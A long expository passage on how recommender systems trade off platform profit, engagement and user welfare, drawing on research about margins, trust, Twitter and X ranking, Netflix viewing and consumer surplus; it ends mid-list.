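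Assuming that every recommendation leads to a purchase favours profit-seeking, so the researchers dropped that assumption and made the chance of a purchase fall steeply as the predicted rating fell. Profit then peaked at a threshold of about 4.5 and declined below it, because the more profitable films no longer made up for the lost purchases. Every profit-aware setting they tried still earned more than ranking by predicted rating alone, which earned $1.30 per user. The result suggests that giving a little weight to margins harms users very little, but it depends on profits being assigned at random. Because a film's profit was unrelated to its appeal, the well-liked films nearly always included a profitable one. The trade-off would be much harder for a shop whose high-margin goods are mostly ones people don't want.

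### Five families of method

Multiplying by a margin is only one way to put economics into a recommender. De Biasio and colleagues sort the papers in their review into five families, two that start from the customer and three that start from the organisation.

Price-sensitive systems learn what each user is willing to pay. A customer who always buys cheap shoes will probably want a cheap coat, even if the shop has never sold them one. In an experiment the review describes, ordinary recommenders did about 40% worse in product categories that were new to a user, and a model that applied price preferences from other categories improved on the best existing methods by 43%. These systems are designed to raise sales through better matches, but they don't always raise profit, since a system can become better at predicting cheap purchases and worse at predicting expensive ones.

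Models of economic utility estimate how much another purchase is worth to the user. Someone who has just bought a laptop hardly needs another, while someone who has bought dog food will soon need more. One such model gives q units of an item a utility of $\rho q^{\xi}$, where ρ is the user's interest in the item and ξ lies between 0 and 1. A second unit adds about 7% of the first unit's value if ξ is 0.1, and about 87% if ξ is 0.9. The system learns ξ from people's repeat purchases.

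The formulas for the four films belong to the third family, profit awareness. Some of its methods re-rank a finished list, and others build profit into the model's training. The fourth family is promotion, in which the platform also changes prices or packages. It may discount a camera and recommend a full-price lens with it, or offer a personal price based on an estimate of what the customer would pay. With these methods, it is also hard to tell whether the recommendation or the discount led to the sale, because the two work together.

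The last family looks at long-term value. Its central idea is customer lifetime value, the expected worth today of all the money a customer will bring in:

$$\text{CLV}_u = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \frac{E[m_{u,t}]}{(1+r)^t}$$

Here $m_{u,t}$ is the margin the platform earns from user u in period t, and r is the rate at which it discounts later income. Suppose a subscriber brings in 10 dollars of margin a month and 95% of subscribers stay from one month to the next. Ignoring the discount, a subscriber is worth 200 dollars on average. If better recommendations raise the retention rate to 96%, that rises to 250 dollars. The extra 50 dollars per subscriber would justify giving up a good deal of margin on particular films, so the platform could rank some lower-margin films higher.

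It is hard to find out which recommendations have that effect. Two studies in the review used data from a Japanese cartoon service and a Japanese music shop to find purchase patterns typical of the most valuable customers, then recommended items that would move other customers towards those patterns. But valuable customers may buy certain items because they are already keen, in which case getting someone else to buy the same items won't make that person keen. The studies reported longer subscriptions and more purchases, but these results came from simulations of customers' behaviour. More recent methods use reinforcement learning, in which a system tries different recommendations and adjusts to the rewards that follow. Some credit each step towards a purchase, such as a click or an addition to the basket, with a share of the eventual profit.

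Across all five families, researchers tested their methods offline more often than on live users, which is a particular weakness for methods that aim to change what people buy.

### When somebody else pays for the place

A platform can earn money from an item's provider as well as from the user. On many marketplaces, a provider can sponsor a product and pay the platform whenever a user interacts with it. De Biasio and colleagues describe a method that ranks such items by a weighted sum of the user's predicted interest and the advertising revenue from the interaction. The method also limits how many sponsored items a list can hold.

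Sponsorship can change the order of the four films. Film D, from the large studio, has an expected profit of 0.20 dollars. If the studio offers the platform 0.60 dollars for each rental, the platform earns 1.10 dollars per rental and the expected profit rises to 0.44 dollars. This beats film C, as would any payment above 0.50 dollars per rental. The payment doesn't make the film better, and only 30% of its renters later say it was worth their time. With an ordinary margin, the platform and the user at least both want the item to be one the user will buy. Paying the platform per rental preserves this shared interest, but paying per click weakens it, because the platform then earns from people who look at the film and leave.

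### The price of a sale is not the platform's income

The formula needs a margin, but marketplaces often use the price instead. *Value-aware Recommendation based on Reinforced Profit Maximization in E-commerce Systems* (Pei, Lin and colleagues, 2019) describes a system at the Chinese company Alibaba that gives a money value to several kinds of behaviour, because purchases are rare. The data held 670 million clicks and 60 million additions to a basket, but only 3 million purchases. The system values each action at the item's price multiplied by the chance that the action leads to a purchase. If 1% of clicks on a 200-yuan coat end in a sale, each click counts as 2 yuan.

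This gives the system far more to learn from, but it measures gross merchandise value (GMV). Pei and colleagues use "GMV" and "profit" interchangeably, but a marketplace's profit can be much lower than its GMV because most of the price goes to the seller. For example, a customer might be equally likely to buy two travel add-ons, one priced at 100 yuan with a 10% commission for the platform and the other at 60 yuan with a 30% commission. Ranking by GMV would put the first on top, even though the platform would earn 10 yuan from it and 18 yuan from the second.

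Huang, Tian and colleagues (2026) handle the difference more carefully in *PEETS*. Their system recommends extras such as flight protection to people buying tickets on Fliggy, Alibaba's travel site, and ranks them by the chance of a purchase and the price. The researchers state that the resulting sales value is distinct from net revenue, which can depend on commissions, refunds and the rules for settling accounts. In a 14-day test with about 20,000 users a day in each group, the system raised GMV per user per day, counted before refunds, by 8.2% over the company's existing rules. The number of extras sold per hundred tickets fell slightly, from 33.83 to 33.32.

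Such gains can come from selling more expensive items. In a separate comparison, Huang and colleagues kept the predictions fixed and changed only the weight on price. GMV was 141,725 yuan with no weight on price and 173,260 yuan, or 22% more, with the highest weight they tried. Their figures imply that customers bought about 2% fewer extras, at an average of about 59 yuan instead of 48. The platform may well have earned more too, but we would need to know the commissions to be sure.

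Refunds matter here because the test could not rule out an increase in ticket cancellations that the researchers had called unacceptable. Before the test, they had set a limit of 0.10 percentage points on the increase. The measured rise was small, from 1.80% to 1.83% of bookings, but the upper end of its margin of error was 0.137 percentage points. The test did rule out unacceptable increases in complaints and abandoned checkouts.

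### The trust objection

Every formula so far values each showing of an item separately. But a user who gets a poor suggestion may ignore it and then pay less attention to the next one, or eventually shop elsewhere. Ranking by $p_i v_i$ accounts for the lost sale but not for these later effects. The objection to ranking by margin is that it erodes users' trust, and the lost revenue won't appear in the accounts until later.

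In one study that Jannach and Adomavicius cite, biased recommendations lowered people's trust, as irrelevant ones do. Short tests are poorly suited to detecting such harm. Jannach and Jugovac retell a case from Microsoft's search engine, Bing, where a bug made the results much worse during a test. Searches per user rose because people had to try more often to find what they wanted. Anyone looking only at that number would have concluded that the bug was good for business. De Biasio and colleagues describe another harm, which is that sellers have a reason to raise their prices if a platform favours high-margin items.

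In *Recommended for You*, Hosanagar, Krishnan and Ma (2008) gave the main reply. They accept that trust matters and ask when a company can profit by giving some of it up. Their example of a company balancing trust and profit is Netflix, which then rented out DVDs by post and filtered its recommendations to avoid new releases that were in high demand and expensive to stock.

Their model has a shop and a customer who meet repeatedly. The customer is in one of two states, high trust (H) or low trust (L). In each period the shop recommends one product, and the customer buys one product or none. A recommendation makes a product temporarily more attractive, by an amount $\delta_H$ if trust is high and a smaller amount $\delta_L$ if it is low. Product j has an underlying relevance $V_j$, and in state S the chance that the customer buys it is

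$$P_S(j) = \frac{e^{V_j + \delta_S I_j}}{1 + \sum_l e^{V_l + \delta_S I_l}}$$

where $I_j$ is 1 for the recommended product and 0 for the others. The 1 in the denominator stands for buying nothing. If the customer buys the recommended product, trust is high in the next period. If not, trust is low. The shop wants the largest total profit over time, with each period's profit worth β times as much as that of the period before (β is below 1).

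Hosanagar and colleagues consider a shop that can recommend either a more relevant product or one with a higher margin. When customers' trust is high, the shop should recommend the high-margin product if its margin is large enough, and the relevant one if the margins are close. When trust is low, recommending the relevant product may be more profitable in the long run, even though it earns less now, because a purchase restores trust and makes later recommendations more effective.

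For the case where both the gap in relevance and the gap in margin are very large, they derive an exact condition. With low trust, the relevant product is the better choice if

$$e^{\delta_H} > \frac{1+\beta}{\beta}\, e^{\delta_L} - \frac{1}{\beta\, e^{\delta_L}}$$

A recommendation multiplies the odds of buying the recommended product by $e^{\delta}$. Suppose a distrusted recommendation multiplies the odds by 1.2 and the shop discounts the future lightly, with β at 0.9. Repairing trust then pays if a trusted recommendation multiplies the odds by more than about 1.6. If β is 0.5, the threshold rises to about 1.9. A shop that is impatient, or whose customers follow recommendations about equally whether they trust them or not, does better by always recommending the high-margin product.

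So under this rule, a profit-seeking platform is certain to look after trust only when trust is worth enough. The model also assumes that buyers are satisfied with what they buy. The researchers made this assumption for "search goods", which buyers can judge before paying, and say that the model would need extending for goods people can judge only by using them. Films are in the second group. Half of the people who rent film C later say it was not worth their time, but the model would record them all as customers whose trust was intact.

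Hosanagar later helped to test a profit-based recommender on real customers. In *Incorporating Profit Margins into Recommender Systems*, Panniello, Gorgoglione and colleagues (2014) ran a randomised online field experiment that compared it with a content-based recommender, which suggests items similar to those a customer has liked. Customers received the recommendations by email. The profit-based recommender earned more, and customers used it and bought from it at the same rate as the content-based one. A survey at the end of the experiment showed no significant differences in trust.

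This is the best direct evidence on the question, and it goes against the simplest form of the objection, that any attention to margins will drive customers away. It doesn't settle how far a platform can go in favoring margins. Finding no significant difference in trust doesn't show that trust was equal, and Jannach and Adomavicius cautiously report no immediate loss of trust. The survey also found that people trusted recommendations more when they were more accurate and more varied, so a version that gave up more accuracy for margin would probably have lost some trust.

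Simulations can follow customers for longer, but they have to assume how trust works. Ghanem, Leitner and Jannach (2022), in *Balancing Consumer and Business Value of Recommender Systems*, simulated customers who may accept worse recommendations for a while but can lose trust over time. A mixed strategy earned about 20% more than recommending only what suited customers or only what was most profitable. The experiment and the simulation both support giving profit margins some weight in recommendations, though the right amount will depend on how quickly a platform's users lose trust and how easily they can leave.

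Keeping users' trust also takes less than serving them well. Hosanagar and colleagues calculated how their rule affects customers' welfare, measured by the relevance of what people buy. Customers are worse off whenever the shop recommends something other than the most relevant product, even if they still trust the shop. If the margin is very high, the shop gains more than its customers lose. But if the margin is only just high enough to make the less relevant recommendation profitable, the shop gains almost nothing and its customers lose more than it gains.

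## Does engagement show what users value?

A purchase shows that somebody wanted an item enough to pay for it. On streaming services and social networks, another film or post usually costs users nothing extra, so these companies rarely get that evidence and rely mostly on engagement. In the four-film example, the expected viewing each time a film fills the slot is 15 minutes for films A and B, 12 for film C and 28 for film D. A service that wants the most viewing would show film D, though the people who rent it are the least likely to say later that it was worth their time.

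### The case for watching what people do

The argument for engagement starts from revealed preference, the idea in economics that people's choices show what they want. Someone who watches a film for 70 minutes gives up whatever else they could have done with that time. Answering a survey takes little effort, so people may answer carelessly or say what sounds respectable. A platform that ranks by behaviour also avoids deciding for its users what they ought to like.

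Engagement data is also plentiful. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) point out in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* that platforms can record engagement for every user, whereas satisfaction surveys produce orders of magnitude less data.

Ranking by predicted engagement also seems to keep people on a service. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop whose 18 participants included staff from seven large platforms. Several platforms had kept some users on a roughly chronological feed for months or years. Those users spent much less time on the service and were less likely to stay. In experiments in 2020, a chronological feed cut time spent over three months by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. Users in Twitter's long-running chronological group saw about 38% fewer posts a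 day.

These published figures measure use, which predictably increases when feeds are ranked for engagement. The evidence on retention comes mainly from what platform staff told the workshop. The experiments also do not compare pure engagement ranking with pure chronological order, because the normal feeds took account of quality as well and the chronological feeds kept some filters.

### How much engagement Netflix's recommender adds

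*The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, revised in June 2026, gives a much more detailed estimate for one service. The researchers used the viewing records of about two million Netflix users in the United States over 35 days in early 2025, when the catalogue held about 7,000 titles. They treated each day as a choice between watching one title and watching nothing. In simplified form, the appeal of title j to user i is

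$$u_{ij} = a_i \cdot b_j + \sum_r \beta_{jr} I_{ijr} + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

$a_i$ describes the user's current tastes, which the model estimates from what they have watched, and $b_j$ describes the title. $I_{ijr}$ is 1 if Netflix shows the title in part r of the home page, and $\beta_{jr}$ is the boost the title gets from being shown there. The last term represents chance.

The boost is hard to estimate because Netflix recommends titles to the people most likely to watch them anyway. The researchers relied on the randomness that Netflix builds into its recommendations to keep learning about tastes. They checked the model against an experiment that randomly showed some kinds of title more often and others less. The model's predictions of where viewing would shift had a correlation of 0.86 with the actual shifts.

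The researchers used the model to simulate Netflix with different recommenders. They defined engagement as the chance that a user plays something on a given day. Engagement would fall by 16% if the recommendations were random, by 12% if everyone saw the same popular titles, and by 4% under matrix factorisation, the kind of method Netflix used about ten years earlier. The losses would probably be larger in reality, because users would come to trust the recommendations less. Even so, 16% is far below the 75% of viewing that Netflix once traced to recommendations, because people open Netflix to watch something and most would find something even with worse recommendations.

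A user to whom Netflix recommends a title is much more likely to watch it than an average user who doesn't see it recommended. The study also splits this gap into three parts. Selection accounts for 51.3%, because Netflix picks people who were already more likely to watch. Exposure, the effect a recommendation would have on an average user, accounts for 6.8%. Targeting accounts for 41.9%, because the people Netflix picks respond more strongly to the recommendation than an average user would.

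Suppose, using invented figures close to these shares, that 1 in 1,000 average users would watch a film without a recommendation and 3 in 1,000 would watch it with one. Among the users Netflix picks, 16 in 1,000 would watch it without a recommendation and 30 with one. The difference between picked users with a recommendation and average users without one is 29 per 1,000. Selection accounts for 15 of these (16 minus 1) and exposure for 2 (3 minus 1). The other 12 are the targeting effect, because the recommendation adds 14 viewers per 1,000 among the picked users but only 2 among average users.

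The system finds people for whom a suggestion makes a difference, rather than just pushing whatever it displays. This is good evidence that it helps match people to titles, but the researchers leave open whether the extra viewing is worth people's time. A recommendation may introduce a user to a film they would love, or it may just make a tolerable one convenient to watch. The model gives both the same kind of boost and counts both as a play.

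### An impulsive self and a reflective self

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan argue that a platform that cared only about its users' happiness could still produce the kind of bad feed that critics often blame on the pursuit of advertising money. They compare the platform to a party host who notices that a guest has emptied a bowl of crisps. The host could conclude that the guest loves crisps and refill the bowl, when the guest was hoping somebody would take it away.

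Their mathematical model divides the user into two selves. The reflective self, which they call system 2, cares about what the user gets out of a visit. The impulsive self, system 1, reacts only to the item on the screen. The platform shows one item after another, and four quantities determine what happens:

- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self while it is still interested.
- q is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more. Once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it.
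- W is what the user could gain elsewhere in the time one item takes.
- p is the chance that an item appeals to the impulsive self, in which case the user moves on to the next one without thinking about leaving. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

A visit then has two phases. The user begins by watching items the reflective self wants. This phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each brings a net gain of v − W. After that the user would like to leave but can do so only when an item fails to hook the impulsive self. The second phase lasts p/(1 − p) items on average, and each costs the user W. Adding the phases gives the expected session length T and the expected net utility S:

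$$E[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad E[S] = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

The reflective self also decides whether to visit at all. It knows roughly what a visit is worth after accounting for the time it will lose to impulse, and stays away if that value is negative.

Suppose the user wants five items on average (q is 0.8), each worth 2, and could gain 1 per item elsewhere. The table shows what happens as the platform's content becomes more moreish and nothing else changes.

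| p | Average session (items) | Net utility of a visit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.2 | 5.25 | 4.75 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 5/6 | 10 | 0 |
| Above 5/6 | 0 (the user stays away) | 0 |

Raising p from 0.2 to 0.8 lengthens the session from 5.25 items to 9 and cuts net utility from 4.75 to 1. A platform that watches only session length would consider this a success and keep raising p. Engagement would climb to 10 items and then drop to zero, because past that point a visit leaves the user worse off than staying away. In the model, this is why heavy users sometimes delete their accounts without warning. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when a platform can change only p, the setting with the longest sessions always leaves the user with a net utility of zero.

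Longer sessions can also mean that the user gets more value. If p stays at 0.2 and q rises to about 0.886, the user wants 8.75 items instead of five. The average session is again 9 items, but a visit is now worth 8.5. A platform that knows only session length can't distinguish this user from the one who gains 1.

Maximising engagement can still serve users well. Kleinberg and colleagues show that it gives users nearly the best result available if nothing on the platform is very moreish and all of it is of roughly equal value. They also show that it can fail in only two ways. The most engaging content may be more moreish than the best content, or it may hold users' interest for longer while giving them less value per item. An example of the second is a long series of instructional videos when one short video would have answered the question.

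Moreishness is not always bad either. Content that hooks people is often more enjoyable, and when it is, engagement and utility can rise together for a while before they diverge. A break reminder in the feed is neither moreish nor valuable in itself, but it could help users a lot on a platform full of moreish content, though it would change little elsewhere.

The argument is purely theoretical, so it shows how engagement can mislead but not how often it does. It also assumes that reflective preferences are a better guide to what people value than impulsive choices. Someone who spends an evening on silly videos and regrets it the next morning may have needed the rest and be wrong to regret it. But this possibility isn't enough to defend revealed preference. That would take a reason to think that impulsive choices are generally the better guide, beyond the fact that people make them.

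In the model, the reflective self decides whether to visit, which suggests that platforms should treat a return visit as better evidence of value than a long session. It is still weak evidence, because the user who gets a value of 1 from each visit keeps coming back, just as the user who gets 5 does. Retention therefore shows that a service is better than the alternatives, but not how much better.

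### What Twitter users said about their own feeds

Researchers can test whether clicks and considered judgments differ by showing people their own feeds and asking what they think of the posts. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues did this with 806 users of Twitter (now X) in the United States in February 2023.

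Participants installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's ranking would have shown them, while hiding the page from them. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts each participant followed. They mixed the two sets in random order and asked participants what emotions each tweet's author expressed, how the tweet made them feel, whether it was political, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. The chronological set served as a comparison because people choose whom to follow. If the ranked tweets were angry only because the accounts a participant followed were angry, the chronological tweets would be equally angry.

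The researchers compared tweets selected by Twitter's ranking with chronological tweets, measuring each difference in standard deviations (SD) of people's answers about the chronological tweets. Authors expressed more anger in the selected tweets (0.47 SD), and the gap was larger among political tweets (0.75 SD). The selected tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents (0.24 SD each). After reading them, people felt worse about those opponents (-0.17 SD) and slightly better about their own side (0.08 SD). Readers felt happier (0.12 SD), but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. The researchers had expected the ranking to make readers happier and less angry, because platforms test their rankings for retention.

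When asked what they wanted, participants rated the tweets selected by engagement ranking only slightly higher overall than the chronological ones (0.06 SD), and they rated the selected political tweets lower than the chronological political tweets (-0.18 SD). The audit therefore doesn't support the claim that people dislike what engagement ranking gives them overall, but it does show that they preferred chronological order for political tweets. In Twitter's internal tests, the same ranking had made people spend more time on the site.

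Milli and colleagues then tested a feed based on what users said they wanted. They scored roughly twenty tweets for each participant by whether that person wanted more like them (1 for yes, 0 for indifferent, -1 for no) and built a new feed from the top ten. It was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than Twitter's selection. But nearly all the improvement came from removing tweets by the other side and tweets that attacked the participant's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. Ranking by what people say they want may therefore make a feed more agreeable but also more one-sided.

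This side effect may not be inevitable. When the researchers broke ties in favour of non-hostile tweets rather than at random, hostile content fell sharply and readers did not see more from their own side. The new feeds also drew on only about twenty tweets, half of which Twitter had picked for engagement. Civil tweets from political opponents may have been scarce in that pool, but a platform would have far more to choose from.

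The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole. The audit also captured each feed at a single moment, so it can't show whether the effects last. In a separate experiment on Facebook and Instagram, which Milli and colleagues cite, changing the ranking for up to three months had no significant effect on how people felt about the other party. But the audit may understate the effect of ranking. If ranking that rewards angry posts leads people to write more of them, the chronological feed was already angrier than it would otherwise have been.

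More recent research on X supports this. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) describes a paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* which found that X's main feed prioritized engagement. The feed also showed more ragebait (posts designed to provoke anger) to people who called themselves Democrats, though the exact reason is unclear.

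### What X counts in 2026

The weights that X published in August 2026 show what it counts as engagement. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a guide to the release, explains that the system now makes about sixty predictions for each post, including whether the viewer will send it to a friend, copy its link, follow or mute its author, or report it.

X gives copying a post's link a weight of 20, a like 0.5 and a report -234. Each weight multiplies the predicted chance of an action, not a count of past actions, so the online claim that one report cancels 468 likes is wrong. People hardly ever report posts, so the predicted chance is tiny and needs a large multiplier to make any difference. Comments in the code confirm that the weights allow for how common each action is. The weights therefore combine a judgment about value with a correction for rarity. An outsider can't separate the two, so the weights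 don't show that X values a copied link forty times as much as a like.

X also gives a weight of 0.004 to each second it expects the viewer to spend on the post. A predicted stay of ten seconds therefore adds 0.04 to the score, as much as an 8% chance of a like or a 0.2% chance of a copied link (ignoring any rescaling inside the model). Lingering is about the least deliberate thing a user can do. When Twitter released an earlier version of its code, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* welcomed the fact that the algorithm did not appear to predict whether people would pause on a tweet while scrolling. It warned that ranking by such signals would promote trashy posts that people can't help staring at.

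Other choices in X's ranking favour deliberate acts. If the viewer and the author follow each other, the reply weight on the author's original posts rises from 5 to 20, so the feed favours friends the viewer is likely to answer. X also predicts negative reactions. heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm*, which covers an earlier 2026 release, lists blocking, muting, reporting and marking a post as "not interested". Such acts are closer to a considered opinion than a pause is, but X is still predicting behaviour.

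### Quality, surveys and who comes back

Cunningham and colleagues describe two kinds of signal that platforms commonly add to engagement. A quality score rates the item itself, regardless of who sees it. The score may come from paid raters or from software that detects spam or clickbait (headlines that promise more than they deliver). An item survey asks a small random sample of users about a particular post or video, for example whether it was worth their time.

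The largest platforms have said publicly that they use both engagement and surveys. YouTube trains a model on its survey answers to predict what every user would say about every video. Instagram asks whether a short video is entertaining or funny, and LinkedIn predicts whether a post offers knowledge or advice. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop were already using surveys to rank items. But the predictions are rough. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers.

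Many participants in the workshop had found that people engaged more with worse items, especially among posts about politics and health. This suggests that quality scores are not redundant with engagement. Facebook's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in 2018 that people engage more with posts that come close to breaking the rules, even when they later say they dislike them. In 2021 Facebook stopped using predicted comments and shares as a reason to promote political posts.

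The best evidence comes from experiments that ran long enough for users to change their habits. Facebook removed several quality scores from the ranking for a random group of users. The most important of these scores penalized clickbait and pages full of advertisements. After a month the group was more active than other users, viewing about 0.4% more posts, but after two years it was less active. YouTube made the opposite change, demoting videos it classed as trashy or sensational. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it was higher than in a comparison group.

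Both results fit the two-selves model. Worse content held people's attention in the short run, but they later used the service less. The results are also evidence against using engagement to serve the platform's own interests, since a company that judged these changes after a month would have made the choice that eventually reduced activity.

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) draws on a later workshop with 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Participants agreed that short-run and long-run effects seldom point in opposite directions, and suspected that the public literature exaggerates reversals because they make better stories. In 200 tests at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time.

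But the experts said reversals are more common for three kinds of change: aggressive attempts to make money from game players, some price tests, and changes to the quality or relevance of content. When Facebook began sending only the most relevant notifications, for instance, time spent fell at first but was higher than in the comparison group a year later. Short-run engagement is therefore a decent guide for most product decisions but a poor one for deciding how much clickbait to show. The evidence for this is thin, because both workshops cite the same Facebook and YouTube experiments and few platforms run tests that last for years.

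Some kinds of engagement also predict retention better than others. Cunningham and colleagues report a common industry view that actions that take time, effort or intent, such as writing a long comment or bookmarking a post, are the most valuable. In 2012, YouTube switched from maximising clicks to maximising a mixture of clicks and watch time, and reported fewer clicks at first but better retention later. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) found that saving items and exploring in depth were among the best predictors of later use, while heavy but shallow browsing was often misleading. People also returned about two hours sooner after longer sessions.

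That last result may not count against the two-selves model, because it compares sessions that happened to be long with sessions that happened to be short. Sigerson and colleagues explain that people with plenty of free time use a service a lot now and will use it a lot later, whatever it shows them. Making someone's session longer might not bring them back any sooner.

The evidence linking survey answers to retention is weaker than the evidence for quality scores. Several platforms told the 2024 workshop that at least one of their survey models was associated with better long-term retention, but others did not, and Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence of a link. Using surveys in ranking does change what people see. When Facebook added predicted answers to the "worth your time" question to its ranking of political posts, misinformation received 12% fewer views in a 15-day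 test.

Switching off engagement ranking isn't enough to have that effect. In the 2020 experiments, switching to a chronological feed raised the share of content from untrustworthy sources by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. The ordinary feeds used quality scores as well as predictions of engagement, and the switch removed both.

### Users who try to steer

All of these arguments treat behaviour as something the platform observes. But users know that the platform tracks what they do, and some change their behaviour to influence what it recommends. For example, they skip a video they would enjoy to avoid getting fifty more like it. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, studies when this strategy can work.

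In Shirali's model, the reflective self decides whether to start on an item and the impulsive self decides how long to continue. The algorithm maximizes engagement time. One of the paper's examples is a listener who wants calm music while working but is also a fan of a singer whose songs are distracting. Suppose the singer's songs keep her listening for 50 minutes and calm music for 20. If she accepts whatever comes up, the algorithm gets more engagement by playing the singer. For calm music to produce more listening time on average, she has to accept the singer less than 20/50, or 40%, of the time. Each time she refuses, she also gives up songs she would have enjoyed a little.

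Refusing helps the listener only later, when the recommendations improve. Shirali proves that users who look far enough ahead can steer the algorithm towards their own interests, while those who don't end up serving the algorithm's objective. The distance they must look ahead, called the critical horizon, can be long, especially when many other users do want the singer, because the algorithm then takes longer to detect that this listener is different. Shirali calls this the burden of alignment.

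In the model, the algorithm has a great deal of information about how users behave, so steering may be harder for real users than in the model. Steering also complicates the case for revealed preference. If people skip things they like in order to influence later recommendations, a platform that treats each skip as a lack of interest will misjudge what they enjoy.

Shirali's remedy is to let users signal that they don't want an item without giving up on the session. They do this by making a small, visible effort that brings them no direct benefit, such as clicking an extra button. Even a slight effort makes the signal credible and considerably reduces how far ahead users must plan.

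Many platforms already have buttons of this kind, and the evidence suggests that they work for the few people who use them. Facebook found in 2022 that people used negative reactions only about 0.5% as often as positive ones. Yet when it used the negative reactions to predict what people would dislike, the measure of whether posts were worth people's time rose by 3.3%, and inflammatory viral content fell by 8% to 10%. At most platforms in the 2024 workshop, only a few percent of users used any control other than the follow button, although one platform had increased participation up to tenfold by changing how it offered the controls.

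Even settings that users control deliberately are hard to interpret as preferences. Cunningham and colleagues quote an internal document from Meta about the option to hide the number of likes on posts. When users had to turn it on, 0.72% did so. When it was on by default, 35% left it on.

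## Can users' welfare be measured and made the target?

A platform that wants to make its users better off first has to decide what being better off means. Philosophers usually divide theories of well-being into three groups. Desire theories hold that a person's life goes well when they get what they want. Experience theories, such as hedonism, hold that only the quality of a person's experience counts. Objective-list theories hold that certain goods, such as knowledge, friendship and health, benefit people whether or not they want them.

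All of these theories have well-known difficulties. People sometimes want things out of ignorance and are sorry when they get them, so many desire theorists count only the wants a well-informed person would have. Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give someone a lifetime of pleasant illusions. Many people say they would refuse to use it, which suggests that they care about more than how life feels. An objective list raises the question of who should decide what goes on it.

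A film service would also measure different things under each theory. On a desire theory, it could watch what users choose, work out what they would pay, or ask them what they want. On an experience theory, it would ask how they feel during a film or just after it, much as the Twitter audit asked people how each tweet made them feel. On an objective-list theory, it might measure what viewers learned or how much sleep they lost, even if they didn't want to learn or sleep. The main methods in recommender research rely on users' choices and judgments, so they are closest to the desire and experience theories.

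When viewers later say a film was worth the time, they may mean that it was what they had hoped for, that they enjoyed it, or that it taught them something, so their answer fits more than one theory of welfare. In the four-film example, film B is the most likely to be rented and later called worthwhile. The table shows the result if the service also subtracts the renters who don't call the film worthwhile.

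| Film | Renters who call it worthwhile, per 1,000 users shown it | Renters who don't | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 200 | 300 | -100 |
| B | 270 | 30 | 240 |
| C | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| D | 120 | 280 | -160 |

Film B ranks first on both measures. But if we subtract disappointments, showing film A or D is worse than leaving the slot empty. Subtracting them assumes that a disappointing film is exactly as bad as a worthwhile film is good, which we can't check from yes-or-no verdicts.

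### What shoppers gain, in money

Economists usually measure what buyers gain by consumer surplus, which is the most a buyer would have paid for an item minus its price. When finding the item takes effort, the cost of that effort comes off too:

$$CS_{ui} = w_{ui} - p_i - c_{ui}$$

Here $w_{ui}$ is the most that user u would pay for item i, $p_i$ is the price and $c_{ui}$ is the cost of the search. Suppose a bestseller list leads a shopper to a 50-dollar lamp that they would have paid 60 for, after a search that costs them 2 dollars' worth of trouble. Their surplus is 8 dollars. If a personalised list instead leads them to a 55-dollar lamp that they would have paid 80 for, after a longer search that costs 5, their surplus is 20 dollars, even though they spend more money and more time.

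Shops can't observe $w_{ui}$, so researchers infer it from how demand responds to prices. If shoppers will pay 10 dollars more for a lamp with a dimmer, the dimmer is worth about 10 dollars to them.

Donnelly, Kanodia and Morozov (2024), in *Welfare Effects of Personalized Rankings*, applied this approach to a large randomised experiment at an online retailer. Some shoppers saw products in a personalised order, while the others all saw the same bestseller ranking. Personalisation led people to search and buy more. The researchers then estimated a model of how people search and how the retailer ranks products, and used it to infer the retailer's goal. The personalised ranking gave some weight to profit, but shoppers' surplus was still substantially higher than under the bestseller ranking. The researchers suggest that a retailer may have reason to put customers first in order to keep them.

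This is good evidence that a commercial ranking can leave shoppers better off while also pursuing profit. But a bestseller list is a weak baseline, and a ranking that ignored profit might have served shoppers better still.

The gain also depends on how sellers respond. In a study of hotels on a booking platform, Kaye, a researcher at MIT, found that personalisation raised consumer surplus and barely changed the hotels' profits or the platform's revenue, as long as prices stayed the same. But *Personalization, Consumer Search, and Algorithmic Pricing* finds that personalised rankings may lead sellers' pricing software to set higher prices. A seller who cuts a price normally gains some sales by moving up the list. If the list mainly follows each shopper's tastes, a price cut moves the item up less, so the seller has less reason to make one.

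Consumer surplus relies on revealed preference, so it counts a shopper as having gained even if they bought a gadget on impulse and never used it. It also gives more weight to people with more money, because they can pay more for the same benefit. And it requires prices, but social networks don't charge for posts.

### Value as a hidden variable

Psychologists often measure things they can't observe, such as intelligence or depression. They treat each one as a hidden variable and infer it from the answers and behaviour it influences. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021) applied this idea to recommendations in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*. They let V be 1 if the user values an item and 0 if not, and tried to estimate the probability that V is 1 given everything the user did.

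Their method needs one behaviour whose meaning the designer is prepared to assume. They call it the anchor, A. On Twitter they chose the "See less often" button, and assumed that nobody presses it on an item they value. The anchor has to meet three conditions:

- It must carry information about value whatever else the user did. For any pattern of other behaviour, people must press the button at different rates on items they value and items they don't.
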